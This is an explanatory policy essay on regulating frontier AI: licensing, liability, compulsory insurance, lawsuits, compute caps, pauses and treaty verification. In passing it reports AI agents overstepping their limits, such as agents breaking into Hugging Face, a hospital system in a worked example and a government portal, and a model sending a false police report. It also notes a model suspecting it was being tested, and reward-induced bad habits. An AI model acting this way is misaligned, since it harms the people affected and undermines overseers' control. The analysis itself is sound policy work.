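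### Evidence from licensed industries

Most of the evidence on licensing comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Guha and colleagues describe drug-making as notorious for high barriers to entry, citing a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, based on 63 products approved between 2009 and 2018. That figure covers research and development, so it does not show how much licensing adds. Patents also protect established drug companies, and would do so even without the FDA. In a study of high-risk medical devices, novel products faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

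By contrast, licensing did not stop developers from entering the field of medical devices that contain AI. The FDA had approved 950 of these devices by August 2024, including 221 in 2023, up from 64 in 2018. The count doesn't show how many separate companies were involved, however. Most of these devices do one narrow task, which makes them much easier to test than a frontier model.

The FDA's record on speed is also mixed. Its median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have saved some of that time by accepting less evidence. An AI regulator under pressure to clear a queue could do the same, and the public might not notice until something went wrong.

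Occupational licenses have a longer history and a worse reputation. A 2015 White House report found that they reduced employment in the licensed occupations. Other research links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care work, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of something similar. When states licensed medicine, plumbing and cosmetology, racist admission policies at unions and professional schools sharply reduced the number of Black practitioners. But quality improved when states began to license previously unregulated health care work. The gains seem to shrink as requirements get stricter, which suggests that a modest license could provide much of the benefit.

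Kahn defends regulation by pointing to restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 despite its food safety rules, even if large chains find the rules easier to follow. The example shows that licensing and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Cars are a better comparison because making them also takes a great deal of money. Kahn grants that the car industry is fairly concentrated but doubts that regulation is the main reason.

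### Why large companies disagree about a veto

OpenAI lobbied against federal approval in 2026, and Meta and Google objected to SB 1047, which was much weaker. If a license protected the largest companies, they should all want one. Car manufacturers likewise did not ask for the federal safety standards of 1966, which took design decisions away from them.

This record is evidence against a simple theory of capture, but it is not conclusive. A company can dislike a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more, because it would prefer no rule at all. OpenAI may also have wanted a different kind of protection, since its blueprint would have replaced state laws on frontier safety with one federal framework that could not block a model's release.

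Anthropic is the large company that wants the government to be able to block models, so Sacks's accusation fits it better. By August 2026 its annualized revenue was about $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, so the costs of a license would barely affect it. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, spending and ability. He added that whether regulation restrains large companies depends on what it contains. The exemptions in Anthropic's framework would help startups, but they would do much less for a company about to become a serious competitor.

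Anthropic also has a reason to want a license that is unrelated to its competitors. Two days after publishing its framework, it received the government's unpublished June order, which kept its two most advanced models offline for about two weeks. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). With no published test to pass, Anthropic could not know in advance what would satisfy the government. Its framework asks for consistent treatment of models with the same abilities and a fast appeal to the courts, which would also protect small developers from political favoritism.

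Legislators could remove some of the advantages of size. A fee of 0.04 percent of revenue, for example, would still raise $20 million from the company earning $50 billion, but would charge a company earning $500 million only $200,000. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier companies, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. Publicly funded tests would also cost a newcomer nothing, but it would still have to buy the computing power to train a frontier model.

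## Can liability and compulsory insurance change what companies build?

Unlike licensing, liability lets a company release a model without permission but makes it pay if the model hurts somebody. It needs no new agency, because people can already sue companies that injure them. Whether lawsuits change what AI companies build depends on how easily victims can win and how much a company can lose.

### What a victim has to prove

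Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier. The agent breaks into a hospital's purchasing system and shuts it down for two days, which costs the hospital $20 million. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it has to rely on tort law, which lets people sue over harm outside any contract.

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Both are difficult to prove because the developer holds the evidence about how it trained and tested the model. A court also needs some idea of what a careful developer would have done, and the industry has few settled practices to judge by.

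Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a person hurt by rubble from a dynamite blast and a person whose neighbor's pet tiger bites off a hand. He argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category because it is uncommon and can create large risks for others even when the developer takes care. Very few companies train frontier models, which is the activity Weil has in mind, though a court might hesitate because more than a billion people now use AI.

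Under product liability law, someone hurt by a product can sue over a defect, which may be a manufacturing error, a bad design or a missing warning. Nader's complaint about steering columns concerned their design, and he could name a safer one. A victim of an AI model would often struggle to name a safer design. Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product, and the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* calls the future of such claims uncertain.

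Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others. Juries can normally award them only when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly.

### When the disaster costs more than the company

Even victims who win every lawsuit cannot collect more than the company has. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the company could remove the risk for $2 billion a year, everyone else would want it to.

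But suppose the company is worth $500 billion. If the disaster happens, its owners lose only that much, so their expected loss is $500 million a year. They have no financial reason to spend $2 billion to prevent the disaster. Strict liability doesn't help, because it makes the victims' case easier to win but doesn't give the company more money to pay them. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof.

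Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation is not feasible. He proposes to "pull forward" the liability for these disasters through punitive damages in smaller cases that a company can pay for. Courts would have to be able to award these damages even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

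In the invented example, the company does not pay for $4.5 billion of the expected yearly harm. Suppose the same fault in the model also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing something like the hospital break-in. A court that wanted the company to bear the whole risk would add $45 billion to the hospital's $20 million, since a 10 percent chance of paying $45 billion costs $4.5 billion a year on average. The company could survive that payment, and spending $2 billion to remove the fault would now be worth it.

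The punitive award would be 2,250 times the hospital's loss, which is far outside normal practice. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive awards more than nine times the compensation, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil wants to price a risk rather than punish past harm, but judges might not accept the distinction. A court would also have to estimate the chance of the disaster. If it settled on 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the award would be a tenth as large, and AI experts' estimates differ by much more than that.

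Readers of Weil's summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, worried that companies would prevent only the small cases. In the example, a $100 million filter that kept agents out of hospital systems could save the company $45 billion and leave the disaster just as likely. Weil agreed that this was a potential problem and replied that the formula should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm correlates with the uninsurable one. An agent that ignores its limits in a hospital might ignore them elsewhere, so that case should bring a large award, while a case about a chatbot libeling a politician should not.

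### What an insurer could add

Weil's plan would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage as their models gain dangerous abilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave there.

This kind of insurance would change incentives most for small developers. Take a company worth $1 billion whose model has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 million because they can lose no more than the company is worth. If the law required the company to insure against the full $20 billion, an insurer would charge at least $20 million a year. A $5 million safeguard that removed the risk would then save the company money, provided the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium.

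Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can set each customer's price by its risk, inspect its conduct, refuse to cover it, or pay only if it followed agreed safety practices. Some have also funded safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. These efforts have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once somebody else will pay, and they don't always do so. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, and to others that encouraged box-checking or helped customers hide information. Trout has a professional interest in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

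The largest developers are a harder problem because insurers' funds are also limited. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage on the commercial market, which would pay for 0.4 percent of the hypothetical disaster's cost. The table shows what the company worth $500 billion would pay on average under each rule.

| Rule | Company's expected yearly cost | Worth spending $2 billion on the fix? |
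|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $500 million | No |
| Compensation and $20 billion of compulsory insurance | About $520 million | No |
| Compensation and $45 billion in punitive damages after a smaller incident | About $5 billion | Yes |

Trout accepts that insurers can do little about the limited assets of the largest firms. He expects them to help in other ways, such as correcting founders who are too optimistic about their own models. An executive competing for customers may believe that a disaster is impossible, but an insurer that would have to pay for one has no reason to share that belief.

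AI risks are also hard for insurers to price. Insurers can use past losses to estimate how often houses burn, but they have no such record for AI agents shutting down power grids. AI losses are also less independent than house fires. Houses in different cities rarely burn on the same night, but a fault in a model that millions of businesses use could lead all of them to file claims at once.

For these reasons, Trout doesn't expect a useful market to appear by itself. He wants a law requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with a single specialized insurer. That insurer could be a mutual, owned by its customers, but not a company owned by one developer. A mutual of frontier companies would be only partly independent of them, but each member would have a reason to inspect the others because it would help pay for their disasters.

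### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already works much like this. In the 1950s private companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident could cost more than the companies were worth. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guarantees compensation and limits what the industry can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures.

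| Source of money after an accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance that each plant site must carry | $500 million |
| Contributions from the owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| A possible 5 percent surcharge on those contributions | About $0.75 billion |
| Most that the industry can owe for one accident | About $16.3 billion |

Above that limit, Congress would decide whether to provide more money and where to find it. Below it, victims have a fairly easy case, since reactor owners take on all the liability and must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. But collecting the owners' full contributions would take more than six years, because the law caps them at $24.7 million per reactor per year.

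The system has paid out in only one large accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The insurers paid a total of about $71 million, well within the private cover available at the time.

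Nuclear insurers had to set prices without a history of catastrophes, which suggests that AI insurers could too. Sites with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025 for $500 million of cover, or roughly 0.2 percent. But no American accident has exceeded the private cover, so nobody knows whether the rest of the system would work. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage. The American limit on liability for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents.

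An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes copying most of this for AI. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", and the law would cap what they owed and require them to insure. Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap set well above that limit would still leave the company more exposed than it is now.

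That works for a startup, but a cap low enough for insurers to cover would greatly reduce the liability of a company worth $500 billion. If its liability stopped at $20 billion, its expected loss from the hypothetical disaster would fall from $500 million a year to $20 million. A legislature copying Price-Anderson would do better to require insurance for the first $20 billion and leave liability above that uncapped.

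The comparison with nuclear power has other limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe seem less clear. A reactor accident is easy to recognize, whereas insurers and developers might argue for years over what counts as an "AI incident", a problem that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also raises. The operators of 95 reactors share the cost of an accident, but there are only about five frontier AI companies. Nuclear insurance also depends on licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse permission to build a reactor or shut one down, so the American safety record cannot show what insurance would achieve alone.

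### What insurers cover now

AI insurance is moving away from a compulsory system. Until recently, most business policies neither covered nor excluded AI by name, a situation insurers call "silent AI". Brokers generally expected those policies to pay for the mistakes AI had made so far, such as invented facts or copyright violations. They did not generally expect coverage for catastrophes, because business policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

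Insurers have since begun to exclude AI explicitly. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company hopes to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, claims that ordinary cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). If she is roughly right, insurers cannot simply reuse the conditions they attach to cyber policies.

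These exclusions mostly hurt businesses that use AI. They may also affect developers indirectly, since a customer who cannot buy insurance has reason to ask the developer to cover its losses. Anthropic has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit, according to the documents for its stock market listing (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

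The developers' own insurance is limited. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance for the lawsuits it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic also warns in its filing that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident. A rich company without insurance still has a reason to be careful because it has to pay its victims, but it has no insurer to inspect its work before agreeing to share the risk.

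### Bills for and against liability

The main federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products, settling the argument over whether software counts as one. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue within four years, even over harm that happened before the law passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

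One bill tracked by PolicyRisk would let people sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a product that was dangerous when sold. It has not become law. Under the bill, juries could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself, which would help victims who cannot see inside a model. A product that broke a safety law would count as defective, so a law such as SB 53 might have more effect than its small fines alone would.

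The one-page summary from the AI LEAD Act's sponsors, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites chatbots that contributed to the deaths of several teenagers. Misaligned superintelligence was not the sponsors' main concern. The bill's supporters include Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a campaign group, and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would gain clients.

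In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The European Union still has a revised law on defective products, which covers software, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It compensates only individuals, so the hospital in the example could not use it.

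California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from defending itself on the ground that its AI acted autonomously. This rules out the excuse that most worries critics of the misalignment framing. A 2025 Rhode Island bill came close to Weil's plan, proposing strict liability for some injuries to bystanders when a model does something that would be wrongful if a person did it.

Other bills would have reduced liability. California's SB 813, which the nonprofit Fathom supported, would have given developers a legal defense if private panels had certified their models. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers that published safety reports from liability for mass deaths or enormous damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The Illinois bill is a much better example of what the critics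 fear than most of the laws that mention misalignment, because a company's account of its own safety work would have replaced a victim's right to compensation in such cases.

### Who chooses the fix

A critic of in-house fixes might reject liability for the simpler reason that it keeps all the technical work inside the company, where no outsider approves it. If a court makes OpenAI pay for a break-in by its agent, OpenAI still decides whether to retrain the agent, restrict its access, or pay and change nothing.

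Under liability, someone outside the company determines how much it owes when its AI causes harm. A company can rewrite its safety framework and still comply with SB 53, but it cannot set the hospital bills of people its AI injures. Compulsory insurance limits its choices further, because an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that skips a particular test.

The companies' best argument for self-regulation also supports liability. They say they know more than any official about which precautions work. If so, a rule that makes them pay for harm and lets them choose the precautions uses that knowledge well, and they have little reason to complain that officials didn't specify what to do.

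Weil therefore wants liability to be the main form of AI regulation. In an article for the website Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until governments write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

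The weakness of his position is that someone has to notice the harm, trace it to its source and survive to sue. Services Australia did not know for twelve weeks that an OpenAI agent had accessed its portal. Courts are also slow. The last litigation over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, while a frontier model is out of date within months. Liability works best for harms large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough that courts can still function, so it is better used alongside a reporting deadline or a license than in place of one.

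### Suing to stop development

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida had sued the company in June. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Tech Policy Press.

On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court under California's unfair competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny reports that the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No court had ruled by mid-November.

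The plaintiffs' case rests on misalignment. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and have no reliable way to control them. They cite the Medicare breach, a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic's warning about insurance. They conclude that the companies "must be stopped", although a diagnosis of misalignment supposedly leads to better training.

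Lawsuits to stop the development of superintelligence face serious legal obstacles. No statute bans it, so the judge would have to find that it breaks a more general rule. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they have lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when the main danger lies in the future.

Companies that slowed down voluntarily would run a different legal risk. In September, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A court order would remove that risk, because a company that stops on a judge's order has not made a deal with its competitors.

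## Can limits on computing power or a pause work without the companies' consent?

A lawsuit stops a company only if a judge agrees that it has broken the law, but a government can act earlier by restricting the chips that train the models. People can copy and hide data and algorithms, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped, installed and powered. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all such chips made outside China, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule that binds these suppliers affects every AI company that needs their products, with or without that company's consent.

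Training also takes many chips in one place. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, though it averages perhaps half that over a long training run. At half speed, 50,000 of them would need 46 days to perform 10^26 operations. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

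### From reporting to inspection

The mildest tool is a reporting threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state frontier laws use the same threshold. Reporting rules don't stop training runs, and they can miss serious incidents. SB 53 didn't cover the Medicare breach, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes another hack by OpenAI's models that the law also didn't cover.

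Export controls restrict who can buy advanced AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for selling many of them to China, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls hold back foreign competitors, so an American frontier company can support them without giving up much. Dario Amodei backs three such bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chip-making equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

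Such a check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore that quickly. The check does not show what the chip is computing.

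A cap on training runs would forbid any run above a set number of operations, and a pause would be a cap low enough to stop progress. Enforcing either requires inspectors who can tell a forbidden training run from running models for customers, because the same chips are used for both.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A fixed cap on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^26 operations to reach would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later (a 36-fold drop).

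| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100 chips needed to finish in 46 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 50,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8,300 | 12 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,400 | 2 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 230 | 0.3 megawatts |

By the third year the training would fit in a small part of an ordinary data center. The estimated rate of efficiency gains is an average over several years, and the rate may be rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the research. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers all progress, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the two-year fall in the table would take one year.

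A regulator could cut the threshold sixfold every year to keep up. After four years it would be about 8 × 10^22 operations, and the rule would cover many universities and small firms.

The threshold of 10^26 operations may already miss much of the frontier. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less computation, including some that pushed the frontier forward, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its research.

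Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), argued that Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions, having used more than 10^26. He also guessed that recent improvements had cut the computation required for one of them about threefold. If he is right, a cap at 10^26 would still affect the very largest models, though not for long.

Kaplan also said that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You. An outside limit on the size of a single training run therefore restrains Anthropic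 much less than a limit on its total supply of chips.

### Limiting research instead of single runs

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power used for research that makes models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the model and the chip-hours, and publish the totals. In their example, the cap lowers the share for this research from 66 percent to 20 percent. Serving customers takes 51 percent under the cap, so the company could keep earning money from its existing models.

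They think this basic accounting is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under competitive pressure could label research as something else. They argue that stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 20 percent for research might be using 26 percent.

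A cap on a share of a company's computing power also weakens as the total grows. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20 percent of the new total would exceed 66 percent of the original total in less than a year. The cap would have to tighten regularly or limit an absolute amount.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to let a model's pretraining loss fall below set limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pretraining is the first phase of training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Loss can indicate new abilities before anyone has tested for them.

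Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised the proposal but objected to relying on loss alone, because loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on a broad index of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A company could also make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for good loss figures.

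Kaplan also warned that companies would respond with more reinforcement learning, which can teach models bad habits when a reward is badly designed. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less. He acknowledged that this evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. He would track loss together with ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI research AI does. All of these figures come from inside the companies, so others can't rely on them until outside evaluators with real access have checked them.

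### When a company slows itself down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models without being ordered to. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to resume releases. Earlier that year, it had paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

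Anthropic chose to delay pretraining of its next model from November to January, Amodei announced on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

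The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reached a very different estimate. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The company can improve its algorithms and experiment on smaller models, then start the large run from a better position.

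Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making AI more capable. He wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have modeled both delays.

| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 37 days until superintelligence |
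| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates are not independent of each other. They are also medians of very wide ranges. A wait delays superintelligence by only a few months because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is slightly worse.

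Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. He thinks the car should stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Lifland thinks even a tiny delay has some value because it gives a company practice at slowing down.

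### Why companies want somebody else to make them stop

Each company has a reason to keep developing AI whether or not its competitors stop, because it can take the lead if they do and avoid falling behind if they don't. All of them might prefer that everyone stop, but none will stop alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement with inspections and penalties that make cheating unattractive.

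*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from frontier company employees, makes this argument about countries as well as companies and asks the US government to support an international effort. A report that Fudan University summarizes likewise concludes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by the leading laboratories in several countries.

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could theoretically stop itself. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The prisoner's dilemma explains why a company might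 sincerely want a rule it will not follow alone. It is also a convenient explanation, since a company can call for a halt it doesn't expect and carry on in the meantime.

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well as releases. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind took no more than a day to endorse his call to slow down, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed the idea two days earlier. Nvidia would probably lose sales if frontier companies needed fewer chips.

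### What a treaty would have to check

Whether a slowdown needs a treaty depends largely on how long it must last. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that America's lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions. He also says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause immediately to show it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

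The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers is one of two models that Lifland suggests for such a deal. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone breaking the ban in less time would need a cluster large enough to require monitoring. Inspectors could start with chipmakers' sales records, then visit the sites and check the chips there against those records.

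By the third year in the table above, however, training a model as capable as one that had taken 10^26 operations would require less than half of the treaty's limit. The drafters therefore also want to stop research that makes training more efficient. Such a ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and harder for inspectors to enforce, because a few people with a small computer can test an idea.

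The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, takes nearly the opposite approach to algorithms. It would make progress public, assuming that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. An anonymous poster, backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure threatens this assumption, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another commenter concluded, more modestly, that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

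Anthropic cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty worked for many years but ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors could recognize a missile and confirm its destruction, but countries would keep their chips for legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to keep checking what the chips compute.

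A developer could also evade a chip count by using smuggled chips or by splitting a training run among several smaller sites, though the run would be slower. It could also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less computation. Inspection would still help, because a cheater that must work slowly in small hidden sites is easier to stay ahead of than one that can build openly, but this advantage shrinks every year that algorithms improve.

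Nobody is negotiating such a treaty yet. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the written statements did not mention that agreement. The talks have produced no limit on training and no inspections.

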